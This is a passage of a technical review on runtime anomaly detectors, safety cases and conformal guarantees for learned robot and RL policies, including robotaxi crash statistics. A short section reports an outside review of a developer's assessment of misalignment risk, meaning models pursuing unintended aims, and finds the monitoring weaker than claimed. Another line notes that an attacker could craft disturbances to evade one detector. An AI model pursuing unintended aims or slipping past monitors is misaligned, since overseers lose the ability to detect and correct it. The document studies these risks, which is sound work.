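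$$z_t = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} \big\lVert \hat s_{t+1}^{(m)} - \bar s_{t+1} \big\rVert^2$$

For the push, three models might predict movements of 1.9, 2.0 and 2.1 cm. Their variance is less than 0.01 cm², the same as for the normal box, because the input is the same. All three predictions are wrong by about 1.9 cm, but the score doesn't include the outcome. Disagreement between models can reveal where the training data were thin, such as at the edge of the table, but it misses a change in the world where the data were plentiful. Similarly, SPiDR's simulators would agree about a foggy road if none of them contained fog.

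The probabilistic ensemble dynamics model (PEDM), which Haider and colleagues introduced in 2023, scores the prediction error instead. It uses five networks, each of which outputs a Gaussian distribution over the next state. The detector draws 200 samples from each distribution, compares all 1,000 with the state that actually follows, and keeps the smallest error:

$$z_t = \min_{m,k}\ \big\lVert s_{t+1} - \hat s_{t+1}^{(m,k)} \big\rVert^2$$

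If the predictions centre on 2 cm with a standard deviation of 0.1 cm, the lowest of 1,000 samples will typically be about 1.7 cm. The heavy box moved 0.1 cm, so its score is roughly 2.5 cm², while a normal box scores close to zero. Because the score uses the minimum error, one good prediction is enough to classify a transition as normal. The minimum worked better than the mean, the median or the maximum. Prediction error also consistently worked better than disagreement between the networks, and Haider and colleagues suspect this is because the networks often make the same overconfident mistake.

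PEDM can raise this alarm only after the push. An easy precaution is to have the arm nudge every box before lifting it, so that the alarm can come before the box is off the ground and could fall.

The same method has trouble with a box near the table's edge, because the position is unusual but the box moves as the model predicts. *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026) describes this as a gap in all detectors built on transitions, since the agent can be in an unfamiliar situation where every step remains predictable. In the arm experiment, single-state distance accordingly did best on the displaced box, and PEDM did best on the heavy one.

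A large prediction error is ambiguous too. It can come from an anomaly or from a moment that is always hard to predict, such as the first contact between gripper and box. Mittag and colleagues therefore compare each error e with its normal mean μ and standard deviation σ at the same time step of an episode:

$$z_t = \frac{|e_t - \mu(t)|}{\sigma(t)}, \qquad e_t = -\log q(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)$$

Here q is the probability density that the dynamics model assigns to the observed next state. If the normal error during a grasp is 5 with a standard deviation of 2, an error of 7 scores 1. If the normal error earlier in the episode is 1 with a standard deviation of 0.5, the same error scores 12 there. The detector then averages the last 20 scores. Mittag and colleagues expected a second model that predicts backwards in time to help, but they found no advantage and recommend the forward model alone.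 Even with both models, their detector needs only 1.7 microseconds per transition, compared with 222 for PEDM.

This calibration fits tasks that follow a regular timetable. It would probably suit a car journey less well, since the tenth minute of one trip has little in common with the tenth minute of another. Averaging also makes the score less sensitive to a single failed push, which contributes only a twentieth of the total.

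### Faults that spread over many steps

Some faults never cause a large error at any one step. Nasvytis and colleagues give the example of dust on a camera lens, which shifts a whole series of readings in a similar way. They imitate such faults with noise Y that depends on its own previous value:

$$Y_t = \phi\, Y_{t-1} + \varepsilon_t$$

With φ = 0 the errors are independent, and with φ = 0.95 each error is close to the one before. In the tests, the noise was present from the start, and partway through an episode its correlation changed while its size stayed the same. PEDM often did little better than guessing at detecting this change, because a one-step prediction hardly depends on whether errors persist.

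Their own detector, DEXTER, treats the observations as time series:

1. It takes the last ten values of each state variable.
2. For each variable, it calculates a large set of statistics, such as the maximum, the number of peaks and the correlation between successive values. Aljaafari, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *DEEDEE*, count 794 of them.
3. An isolation forest scores the statistics of each variable. This algorithm splits normal data at random values again and again. An unusual point tends to end up alone after only a few splits, which gives it a high score.
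4. The detector averages the scores over all variables.

Because DEXTER handles each variable separately, it can miss a broken relationship between them. A rising gripper and a box that stays on the table each look normal, and only the combination shows that the arm has failed to lift the box. The heavy box is difficult to detect for a similar reason. DEXTER does not use the agent's actions, and a box that barely moves is normal when nothing pushes it. Averaging the scores also dilutes the signal from any one variable. If one of 25 variables scores 0.9 and the others 0.4, the average is only 0.42. Nasvytis and colleagues add that the fixed window is a limitation and that PEDM is better at detecting severe and sudden changes.

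DEEDEE replaces the 794 statistics with two. One is the mean of the window. The other measures how similar the last value is to the w − 1 values before it:

$$k = c\,\exp\!\Big(-\frac{1}{\sigma^2}\sum_{i=1}^{w-1}(x_w - x_i)^2\Big)$$

The mean responds when the overall level of a signal shifts, and k responds when its shape changes. If the box hangs still, the sum is zero and k is at its maximum, c. k usually falls when the box swings, and engineers have to tune the constant σ, which sets how sharply it falls. Isolation forests then score the two features as in DEXTER. DEEDEE trained in about 2 seconds, compared with 20 minutes for DEXTER and 4 minutes for PEDM, and it detected most of the correlated faults at least as well as DEXTER.

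Aljaafari and colleagues do not explain why the method works on correlated noise, even though neither feature measures correlation directly. A likely reason is that correlated errors stay closer together. For noise of a fixed size and a window of ten, the sum in the formula averages about 22% of its usual value when φ is 0.95, so k rises.

However, neither of DEEDEE's two features depends on the order of the first nine readings, so DEEDEE cannot distinguish a smooth rise from a violent shake through the same heights if both end at the same height. An attacker who knew the formula could design disturbances that leave both features unchanged, and Aljaafari and colleagues call for tests with such deliberate anomalies.

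Very weak faults require a longer memory than ten steps. The cumulative sum method, CUSUM, adds up how far each score A exceeds its normal average Ā:

$$S_t = \max(0,\ S_{t-1} + A_t - \bar A)$$

If a worn joint raises the average score from 0.40 to 0.43, no single step stands out, but the excess adds up to about 3 over 100 steps. Nasvytis and colleagues add CUSUM, which tracks this running sum, to DEXTER. A small deviation takes many steps to reach the threshold, and CUSUM is poorly suited to a brief fault that ends before the sum has grown.

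### Combining detectors

No detector performed best on all nine faults in the lunar lander tests by Mittag and colleagues. Some faults were hard for every method to detect, including delayed observations and a disturbance that acted only when the main engine fired. Running several detectors and responding if any of them raises an alarm catches more kinds of change, but their false alarms also add up.

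*Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) combines two scores for robot policies that choose actions by sampling from a learned distribution. One measures how unfamiliar the observations are, and the other measures how uncertain the policy's actions are. The system predicts failure only if both scores are high, because a robot often succeeds in unfamiliar conditions. This rule still predicted 91% of failures, with far fewer false alarms than a rule that needs only one high score. The paper suggests using the more sensitive rule where a failure could directly endanger people. That seems right, because the stricter rule misses failures in which the policy's uncertainty stays low, and deep networks are often confident when they are wrong.

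## Safety as a reasoned case backed by evidence

The bound in the previous section added up three chances of harm, each taken from a different source. Someone also had to argue that these three covered every way harm could occur. Safety engineers regard that argument as the guarantee. In their view, a learned constraint, a proof, a monitor or a detector can supply evidence for the argument but is not a guarantee by itself.

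A safety case is an argument, backed by evidence, that the residual risk (the risk left after all safety measures are in place) is acceptable for a stated use. A safety case for a delivery robot in a warehouse therefore does not cover the same robot on a pavement, even if its software is unchanged.

Engineers often draw a safety case as a tree. The main claim is at the top, the narrower claims that should jointly establish it are below, and each branch ends in evidence such as a test result or a proof. A critic can then challenge one step at a time. For example, they might accept that the brakes stop the robot within a metre but deny that this is short enough to be safe.

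The case also has to change over time. Haider and colleagues explain that nobody can finish assuring a system at design time if it will work in an open environment. Developers have to keep updating the argument with information from operation, a practice that engineers call continuous assurance. If a near miss shows that an assumption was false, they have to repair the argument or restrict the system's use.

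Dearstyne and colleagues warn that safety cases may reinforce bias, because people who set out to support a claim tend to find support for it. So their framework asks developers questions instead of giving them claims to affirm. But questions help only if the person answering has some reason to look for problems. Another remedy is to have a separate team look for failures.

### The six stages of AMLAS-RL

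*Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues, 2025) describes a procedure for building a safety case around a learned policy. The procedure, AMLAS-RL, adapts AMLAS, an existing method for networks that learn from labelled examples. Each stage produces part of the argument and the evidence for it. After a failure, developers return to an earlier stage.

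The example is a simulated two-wheeled delivery vehicle. It has to reach a goal without hitting an obstacle, and it should spend little time in eight unsafe zones that could damage its cargo. The policy receives 48 range readings and sets the speed of each wheel. The vehicle has enough energy for 250 time steps.

1. **Safety scoping.** The engineers describe the vehicle and its surroundings, look for hazards and set requirements. The vehicle must reach the goal before its energy runs out in at least 60% of missions, stay in unsafe zones for no more than 20 time steps, and collide in no more than 10% of missions.
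2. **Requirements for the policy.** The engineers translate these into requirements that the learning team can use. Here they carry over unchanged, because the policy controls the whole vehicle. The engineers also point out that the limits on unsafe zones and collisions can conflict with reaching the goal.
3. **Data management.** An RL agent generates its own data, so the teams write plans for training, internal testing and verification instead of collecting a dataset. The simulator has to behave like the real system and cover the conditions of use. A separate team writes the verification plan, which the developers do not see.
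4. **Learning.** The developers reward the agent for getting closer to the goal and subtract 0.1 for a step in an unsafe zone and 10 for a collision. In 1,000 trials with randomly placed objects, the trained vehicle reached the goal 60.2% of the time, spent an average of 15.9 steps in unsafe zones and collided in 7.6% of missions. The developers passed it on.
5. **Verification.** The separate team runs 500 more random trials, plus 250 in which the vehicle starts 0.2 to 0.3 metres from the obstacle. It also uses 5,000 trials to estimate a simplified probabilistic model of the vehicle's behaviour, which a program then checks against the requirements.
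6. **Deployment.** Engineers test the policy inside the complete system and keep a log of its errors. For an RL agent, the log has to cover sequences of states, since a crash may result from a decision many steps earlier.

The verification team obtained these results:

| | Requirement | Random starts | Starts near the obstacle | Probabilistic model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missions that reach the goal | at least 60% | 60.8% | 57.6% | 60.4% |
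| Average steps in unsafe zones | at most 20 | 15.5 | 23.5 | 17.5 |
| Missions with a collision | at most 10% | 5.4% | 7.6% | 5.8% |

Near the obstacle, the vehicle failed to meet two of its three requirements. Imrie and colleagues therefore advise going back to the third stage, and the vehicle never reaches the sixth. The developers had missed the problem because their averages mixed difficult starts with easy ones, as the crash rate in the fog example mixed foggy days with clear ones. Keeping the verification plan from the developers helped expose the problem.

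However, neither the vehicle's pass from random starts nor its failure near the obstacle is well established on the 60% success requirement. A vehicle with a true success rate of 58%, which is below the requirement, would do as well as this one did from random starts about 11% of the time. A vehicle that just met the requirement would do as badly as this one did near the obstacle about a quarter of the time.

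As written, the limit on unsafe zones applies to every mission, but the teams judged compliance by the average across missions. If half of the missions avoided the zones and the other half spent 31 steps in them, the average would be 15.5 steps and half of the missions would break the limit.

The formulas for the probabilistic model also contain an error. Imrie and colleagues use state 2 for a vehicle that has collided and state 3 for one that has reached the goal, but the printed formula for success requires state 2 with a probability of at least 0.6, so it would require a crash in most missions. The results suggest that the program checked the intended formula, so this is probably a misprint. In a real safety case, an independent reader should catch such errors before anyone relies on the proof.

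### Context, evidence and inference

Haider and colleagues argue that a safety case for a complex system needs a second argument, which explains why anyone should have confidence in the main safety argument. They say doubts can arise about the context, the evidence and the inference.

Doubts about context concern the operational design domain and the kinds of unknown events that could occur in it. The delivery vehicle's safety case assumes that the simulator captures the vehicle and its environment perfectly, and every test ran in that simulator. The results therefore don't cover a slippery floor or a second obstacle, and more trials in the same simulator would not change that. Imrie and colleagues plan to repeat the exercise with a physical robot trained in simulation, which would test the assumption.

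Evidence can be doubted because the results may be unsound or because they may not apply to the right kind of event. A detector that compares single states with recordings can do very well in tests on displaced boxes and still miss heavy boxes. The developers chose the detector based on the unknowns they had imagined, so a mistake about the context also weakens the evidence.

Even sound evidence may not establish the safety claim. Whether an anomaly detector's alarms reduce accidents depends on both the alarm threshold and the fallback. In the case of Waymo's flood recall, the cars detected the water but their response was too weak. Similarly, the teams may have measured the average time in unsafe zones accurately, but a low average does not imply that each mission stayed within the limit.

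More testing strengthens the evidence, but it does not correct a wrong description of the world or a faulty inference. A developer who responds to every doubt with more tests may therefore be strengthening the only part of the argument that was already adequate.

### Standards and law

The older standard for road vehicles, ISO 26262, deals with malfunctions. It relies on worst-case analysis at design time and on checks such as measuring how much of the code the tests run. Such checks reveal little about a neural network, because the same few lines of code run for every input and the behaviour depends on millions of learned numbers.

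ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers harm that occurs while everything works as built. It divides scenarios by whether the developers know of them and whether they are hazardous. The developers must make known hazards safe and search for unknown ones until the residual risk meets a criterion they have set and justified. The standard accepts that some unknown hazards will remain. Haider and colleagues complain that it is vague about what the criterion should be for a machine learning method and how to uncover unknown hazards.

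ISO/PAS 8800, a specification for AI in road vehicles, was still under development when they wrote, and ISO published it in December 2024. The specification applies the same principles to AI, so developers still have to argue for an acceptable level of risk themselves.

European aviation guidance has been slower to cover RL. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency's 2024 concept paper on machine learning covers networks that learn from labelled or unlabelled data and leaves RL to later guidance. The agency does ask developers to define an operational design domain and monitor whether inputs stay within it.

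The EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies, including those that arise in their environment. It mentions backup and fail-safe plans as possible ways to achieve this but sets no failure rate. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amendment had postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already regulates. The duties largely don't apply to cars and aircraft, which the Act leaves to their own sectors' rules.

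### What a run without failures can show

None of these rules removes the need to estimate how often the system fails. The simplest evidence is a series of trials without any failure. If each trial fails with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of n clean trials in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest failure rate that the record leaves open at 95% confidence is the one for which this chance is 5%:

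$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The 3 in the limit 3/n comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3.0. This gives the 3% limit for the robot arm after 100 clean episodes. To show a failure rate below one in a million, a developer needs three million clean trials. One failure raises the limit to about 4.7/n, and two raise it to about 6.3/n.

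The trials also have to be independent. Suppose a developer runs a deterministic policy 1,000 times in a deterministic simulator, from ten starting positions. Each position gives the same result every time, so the developer has run ten trials, not 1,000. If none of the ten fails, the 95% upper confidence limit on the failure rate is 26%, not 0.3%.

Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation applied this calculation to driverless cars in 2016. American drivers had a rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars were no worse, a fleet would have to drive

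$$\frac{3.0}{1.09 \times 10^{-8}} \approx 275 \text{ million miles}$$

without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need about 12.5 years. Estimating the death rate to within 20% would take far longer. It requires about 96 deaths, which at the human rate means 8.8 billion miles. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not establish safety by test driving alone before putting the cars into use.

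### The robotaxi record

Ten years later, Waymo has nearly driven that distance, reporting 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026. Waymo does not say in its safety data what part, if any, RL plays in the driving, so these figures concern driverless cars in general. They are still the best test of how far a record of use can support a safety case.

*Data*, an Arizona news report on Waymo's figures, describes a death during these miles. In September 2025, a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo car, fell, and died after another car hit him and drove off. Waymo's car may have done nothing wrong, but the death still counts because the comparison includes crashes regardless of fault. One death raises the distance needed to match Kalra and Paddock's standard from 275 million miles to about 435 million. Waymo says it has not driven enough to draw statistical conclusions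 about deaths.

For more common kinds of harm, the mileage is ample. Waymo compares its crashes with those of human drivers in the same areas:

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% lower |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% lower |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% lower |

The rates imply about 3 crashes with a serious injury or death, where human drivers would have had about 58. Even allowing for chance, the true rate is unlikely to be above 0.03 per million miles, roughly a seventh of the human rate.

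For other evidence on deaths, Waymo's researchers reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, in simulation and replaced one of the drivers with their software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the conflict, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. This is useful evidence about fatal crashes that people cause, but it can't reveal fatal errors that only a machine would make, because the sample contains no such crashes.

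Comparisons between robotaxi and human crash rates are easy to get wrong. American police recorded 5.9 million crashes in 2022, involving 10.5 million vehicles. The rate was 1.9 crashes, or 3.3 crashed vehicles, per million miles. A robotaxi company counts its own crashed vehicles, so it has to compare its rate with the 3.3. A fleet that drove exactly like the average person would appear to crash about 1.8 times as often if it were compared with the 1.9. People also don't report many crashes to the police, including about a third of those with injuries. Waymo adjusts for this in its figures for injuries of any kind, but not in those for serious injuries and airbag deployments.

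An outside check supports the main result. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a US research body, removed duplicates from federal crash reports for 2021 to 2024 and kept only crashes that a person would probably have reported to the police. Its *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports a crash rate 68% below that of human drivers over about 50 million driverless miles. The injury crash rate was 81% lower, close to Waymo's own figure even though the method and period differ.

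Some of that advantage may come from where the cars drive and whom the study compares them with. Jacobs reports in *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* that half of Waymo's crashes happened on streets with speed limits below 25 mph, compared with 8% of human crashes. The human average also includes drivers who are drunk, tired or looking at a phone. Being safer than that average benefits the public, but a regulator who requires the cars to drive as well as a competent human is setting a higher standard.

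Outsiders cannot calculate crash rates for robotaxi companies other than Waymo. US rules require companies to report crashes but not mileage, and IIHS found that only Waymo publishes its driverless miles. If a safety case cites a low crash rate without giving the mileage, outsiders cannot check that rate.

### New software and new cities

The 3/n rule assumes that the next trial resembles the previous ones. Waymo pools data from many versions of its software because smaller samples would give less certain results. Waymo (2026) also announced a new version of one of its vehicles in October. A series of systems therefore drove the 271 million miles, and the one on the road today drove only part of that distance.

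Suppose an update made the cars as dangerous as human drivers, with 0.21 serious crashes per million miles. Waymo (2026) says that its fleet drives more than 4 million miles a week. If the whole fleet received the update at once, the expected number of serious crashes in the first week would be 0.84, and the chance of seeing none would be 43%. Even if one occurred, the crash rate pooled across versions would still be about 93% below the human rate. To see the change, the developers would need to examine the new version's record separately. They would need about four weeks without a serious crash to rule out a human-level crash rate with 95% confidence, and more than a year without a death on the same version to rule out a human-level death rate.

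The same difficulty is more severe when developers retrain an RL policy. An engineer who edits one rule in a conventional program can often show which behaviour the edit affects, but further training changes numbers throughout the network and can overwrite something the policy learned earlier. The old policy's record still counts as evidence only if the developers can show, with new evidence, that the new policy is no worse in the situations that matter. This is a strong argument for runtime assurance, where the evidence about the monitor and the fallback remains valid when the policy changes.

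The human crash rate used as a benchmark for Waymo varies by city. Human drivers have 0.10 serious crashes per million miles in the part of Phoenix where Waymo operates and 0.39 in San Francisco. Waymo's own rate of crashes with any injury also varies, from 0.52 per million miles in Austin to 0.86 in Los Angeles, so a prediction for Los Angeles based on the Austin figure would have been about 40% too low. These cities get almost no snow, and the published comparison leaves out freeways, so the record provides no guarantee of safety in either condition.

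A fleet's safety record in a new city takes time to become informative. Waymo first analysed Atlanta separately after its cars had driven 5.4 million miles there. They had been in no crashes with a serious injury or death, while human drivers would be expected to have about 1.2 over the same distance. But a fleet as dangerous as human drivers would also have had no such crashes about 30% of the time. Waymo's lower rates of airbag and injury crashes in Atlanta were statistically significant, because those crashes are more common.

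Before each release, Waymo tests the new version against acceptance criteria, and it explains in its safety case why passing those tests means the risk is reasonable. It then uses crash data to check that process, but says the crash record is not meant to establish whether the cars are safe enough.

This is a better use of the record, but if the claim is that the approval process rejects dangerous versions, each release counts as only one trial, however many miles it has driven. Thirty good releases in a row would leave open a 10% chance that the next one is bad. The case for a new version therefore has to rest mainly on the quality of the tests before release.

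### Outside review of an argument about AI agents

Developers of large language models now make similar arguments about agents that they train partly by RL. In August 2026, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published a report on the risk of catastrophic harm from its systems. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on it, notes that the company had raised its rating of the risk from misalignment, meaning models that pursue aims their developers did not intend, from "very low" to "low". In October, METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, published a review of the misalignment argument. METR's best guess was that the risk was low, but mainly because the models had limited capabilities, not because of safeguards or training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods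 would detect a higher risk. Examples left out of the public version also led METR to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. METR thus accepted Anthropic's conclusion but rejected much of the reasoning behind it, and its own main reason, limited capabilities, will no longer hold once the models become capable enough.

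## Whether an anomaly detector can carry a guarantee of its own

A safety case that relies on an anomaly detector needs to state how often the detector raises a false alarm and how often it misses an anomaly. Engineers usually estimate both rates from tests. Some researchers want to prove them instead, so that the detector would itself be a guarantee, not just evidence in a larger argument. They largely succeed for false alarms, using a statistical method called conformal prediction. The five views of a guarantee first conflict over whether anyone can do the same for missed anomalies.

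### How conformal prediction limits false alarms

Conformal prediction turns recordings of normal operation into an alarm threshold. It works with any anomaly score, including the distances and prediction errors described earlier. For the robot arm, an engineer would proceed as follows:

1. Run the frozen policy N times in normal conditions, separately from the runs that trained the detector.
2. Compute one anomaly score for each run.
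3. Sort the scores from smallest to largest.
4. Choose a tolerated false alarm rate ε and use the k-th smallest score as the threshold.
5. Raise an alarm if the score of a new run exceeds the threshold.

Feldman, Vincent and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction*, give the rule for k, in which the brackets mean rounding up:

$$k = \lceil (N+1)(1-\varepsilon) \rceil$$

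With 199 scores and a limit of 1%, k is 200 × 0.99 = 198, so the threshold is the 198th smallest score. If the new run is normal, its score is equally likely to have any of the 200 ranks when combined with the 199 old scores. It exceeds the threshold only if it ranks 199th or 200th, which has a probability of 2/200, or 1%.

The proof holds for any distribution of scores, however good or bad the detector is. Even a detector that gave every run a random score would meet the same 1% limit, so a proven false alarm rate is not evidence that a detector can recognize anomalies.

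A 1% limit needs at least 99 runs, because with fewer the formula gives a rank higher than N. The "+1" matters when there are few runs. With 20 runs and a 5% limit, the correct threshold is the 20th score. An engineer who took the 95th percentile would choose the 19th, and the false alarm rate would be 2/21, or 9.5%. *Robot-WATCHDOG* (2026), a failure detector for robots, leaves the "+1" out of its threshold, so its limit is only approximate.

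Feldman and colleagues point out that the limit holds on average over repeated sets of recordings. An engineer has only one set, which may by chance be unusually calm. With 199 independent runs and a 1% limit, there is about a 9% chance that the true false alarm rate exceeds 2%. With 1,999 runs, that chance is below one in 1,000.

### Limits per step and limits per run

Most detectors compute a score at every time step, and it is tempting to set the limit per step too. At 1% per step, a run of 500 steps has five false alarms on average. If the steps were independent, the chance of at least one would be

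$$1 - 0.99^{500} \approx 99.3\%$$

so almost every normal run would trigger the fallback. As with safety limits per step, clustering may spare some runs, but nothing guarantees it.

The proof also fails for individual steps. Each state depends on the one before, so high scores tend to follow high scores and the ranks are not equally likely. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* avoids both problems by calibrating on whole runs. The engineer takes the highest score in each run and applies the ranking argument to those scores. A run contains an alarm exactly when its highest score exceeds the threshold, so at most 1% of normal runs contain a false alarm. This limit covers new runs up to the length of the recorded ones, since a longer run has more chances to reach a high score.

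Ward, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures*, use this approach for a two-armed robot that handles cables in a data centre. They smooth the scores over 50 steps before taking the maximum. They also average the thresholds from 32 random splits of their recordings. This makes the result depend less on any one split, but the standard proof covers only a threshold from a single split.

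*Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* acknowledges that a constant threshold is simple but raises alarms sparingly. A threshold that varies over the run addresses this. Mittag and colleagues similarly compare each error with its normal level at the same time step. The engineer computes the average score at each time step from one set of normal runs, then measures each run's largest deviation from those averages in a second set. The ranking argument applies to these largest deviations.

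*Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026) uses such a varying threshold to monitor robot policies that take camera images and written instructions. Its main results are averaged over false alarm limits of 15%, 20% and 25%. The guarantee is real, but the loosest limit allows false alarms in up to a quarter of successful runs.

### When new runs no longer resemble the old ones

The ranking argument assumes that normal runs are exchangeable, meaning that every order of the old and new runs is equally likely. Independent runs of the same policy under the same conditions satisfy this assumption.

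The assumption is harder to satisfy for an RL agent because the agent's actions affect its inputs. As *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* (2023) explains, the distribution of runs depends on the controller as well as the environment. Retraining the policy can therefore invalidate the threshold even if the environment stays the same. The fallback can also invalidate it, because after a first alarm it may move the arm into positions that no uninterrupted recording contains. If the policy then regains control, the old limit no longer covers the rest of the run.

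A change in the mix of situations changes the false alarm rate, just as it changed the crash rate in the fog example. Suppose one normal run in ten starts with the box in an awkward position, and the detector raises a false alarm in 10% of those runs and never otherwise. The overall false alarm rate is 1%. At a site where half of the runs start that way, the rate is 5%, even though the recordings included every kind of run that occurs there.

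Ward and colleagues add hardware wear, sensor drift and changes in how people operate the robot. They suggest recalibrating during long deployments, which restores the false alarm limit. But if a joint is slowly failing, recalibration makes its growing errors part of the new definition of normal.

The assumption can fail without much harm. In *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories*, scores on successful runs looked similar for familiar and unfamiliar tasks, and the thresholds seemed to transfer well. This is encouraging evidence about the unfamiliar tasks tested, but the proof doesn't cover them.

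### Why missed anomalies are different

For a threshold c, the two error rates are

$$\text{false alarm rate} = P_{\text{normal}}(z > c), \qquad \text{miss rate} = P_{\text{anomaly}}(z \le c)$$

where z is the anomaly score. Engineers can record as many samples of normal operation as they can afford. They have no samples of the anomalies they failed to foresee, and normal data place no restriction on what those look like.

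Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021) proved in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models* that no method can guarantee better performance than chance without assumptions about which anomalies matter. The inequality of Wan and colleagues implies that, in the extreme case where anomalies produce the same readings as normal inputs, a detector with a 1% false alarm rate misses 99% of the anomalies.

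Recorded failures can supply the missing assumption. Feldman and colleagues showed runs of a drone policy to a person, who stopped each run that looked unsafe. Their system stores the states where the person stopped a run and raises an alarm when the drone comes within a set distance of one of them. They set this distance by conformal prediction on the failures, so the system misses at most a chosen share of future unsafe runs. The proof now limits misses instead of false alarms.

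The limit depends on the number of recorded failures. With 25, the lowest miss rate the ranking argument can support is 1/26, or about 4%. The guarantee also covers only failures that come from the same process as the recorded ones. If a drone has failed only by clipping gates, its proven miss rate doesn't apply to failures caused by a loose propeller.

Other guarantees against misses need similar examples. *Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic* (2026) calibrates on labelled examples of the event to detect, using the hardest one in each run. The monitor then has the chosen probability of catching every occurrence in a new run. *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* also requires data on when the vision system was wrong.

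### A claimed guarantee of detection

Prashant, Easwaran and colleagues (2025), in *Guaranteeing Out-Of-Distribution Detection in Deep RL via Transition Estimation*, claim a guaranteed detection rate for an RL agent without using any recorded anomalies. They want one definition to cover both states that the agent rarely met in training and environments that respond differently. A transition from state s₁ to state s₂ is unexpected if

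$$P\big(\mathbb{E}_{T_t}[s] \ne s_2\big) > \delta$$

where T_t is the transition rule that the agent experienced in training and δ is a tolerance. In words, the next state is too likely to differ from the average next state in training.

Prashant and colleagues intend this definition to flag inherently random outcomes too. If a push sends a ball left or right equally often, the average lies in the middle, so both outcomes count as unexpected however often they appeared in training. Taken literally, the definition would flag almost any transition with continuous readings, because slight noise makes the next state differ from the average. In practice, the detector therefore flags only large differences.

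The detector uses five autoencoders, each of which reconstructs the next state given the previous one. To calibrate it, the engineer runs the agent in the training environment, pools the reconstruction errors of all five networks and sorts them from smallest to largest. The threshold is the error a fraction δ of the way up the list. The detector raises an alarm on a new transition if none of the five errors is below the threshold. Prashant and colleagues state that this guarantees a detection rate of 1 − δ.

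Suppose δ is 0.05. Only 5% of normal errors then fall below the threshold, and the claimed detection rate is 95%. But every error in the list comes from normal operation, so the calibration can bound the alarm rate only in normal operation. On normal transitions, a network's error exceeds the threshold 95% of the time on average across the five networks. An alarm requires all five errors to exceed it, so the false alarm rate is at most 95%. It is also at least 75%, because at least one of the five errors falls below the threshold in at most 5 × 5% = 25% of normal transitions.

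The calibration thus makes 1 − δ an upper limit on the false alarm rate, not a lower limit on the detection rate. Treating it as a guaranteed detection rate requires assuming that anomalies are no more likely than normal transitions to produce errors below the threshold. That is plausible for the heavy box, but flexible autoencoders sometimes reconstruct abnormal inputs too well. Even under this assumption, the guaranteed detection rate with five networks would be 75%, not 95%. Prashant and colleagues acknowledge that a high guaranteed detection rate brings a high false alarm rate, and they leave reducing false alarms to future work.

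The detector still performed well compared with other detectors. Prashant and colleagues tested it in 2,000 episodes for each of four simulated tasks. Half of the episodes were normal, a quarter had random disturbances to the agent's actions, and a quarter had altered physics, such as different gravity. They report AUROC, the chance that a detector scores a random anomalous case above a random normal one. A score of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and 1 is perfect. The table covers the disturbed and altered environments.

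| Task | Prashant and colleagues | PEDM | DEXTER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lunar lander | 0.762 | 0.648 | 0.657 |
| Four-legged robot | 0.814 | 0.799 | 0.671 |
| Pendulum | 0.733 | 0.706 | 0.697 |
| Pole on a cart | 0.747 | 0.691 | 0.706 |

DEXTER did better on disturbed actions in three of the four tasks. These figures don't test the guarantee, because AUROC summarises performance across all thresholds and the guarantee concerns only one. But an AUROC of 0.762 does imply that any threshold that catches 95% of anomalies will also raise false alarms in at least about 20% of normal cases.

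### What normal data alone can teach a detector

More normal data might seem to solve the problem eventually. Fang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, tested this idea mathematically, in work that won an Outstanding Paper award at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. They consider a set of possible situations, each of which pairs a distribution of normal data with a distribution of anomalies. The algorithm receives only normal examples. Detection is learnable if a single algorithm approaches the best available detector in every situation as the number of examples n grows:

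$$\mathbb{E}_S\big[R_D(A(S)) - \inf_h R_D(h)\big] \le \epsilon(n) \to 0 \quad \text{for every situation } D$$

Here R_D(h) is the expected error of detector h in situation D, and A(S) is the detector that the algorithm produces from the normal sample S.

Anomaly detection is not learnable if the set of situations the detector might face includes every possible one. Suppose normal boxes weigh between 0.9 and 1.1 kg. In one warehouse, the anomalous boxes weigh 2 kg, so the best detector accepts everything up to 1.1 kg. In another, most boxes are anomalous and weigh between 1.0 and 1.1 kg, so the best detector rejects that range. An algorithm trained only on normal data, which are identical in both warehouses, produces the same detector for both and must do badly in at least one.

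Fang and colleagues also proved impossibility results for cases in which normal and anomalous data never overlap. The extended version, *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024), shows that for detectors built from standard fully connected networks, detection in such cases is learnable only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital sensors meet this condition in principle, but 25 readings with 100 levels each already allow 10⁵⁰ combinations. It is more practical to design detectors for particular settings than to expect one to work everywhere.

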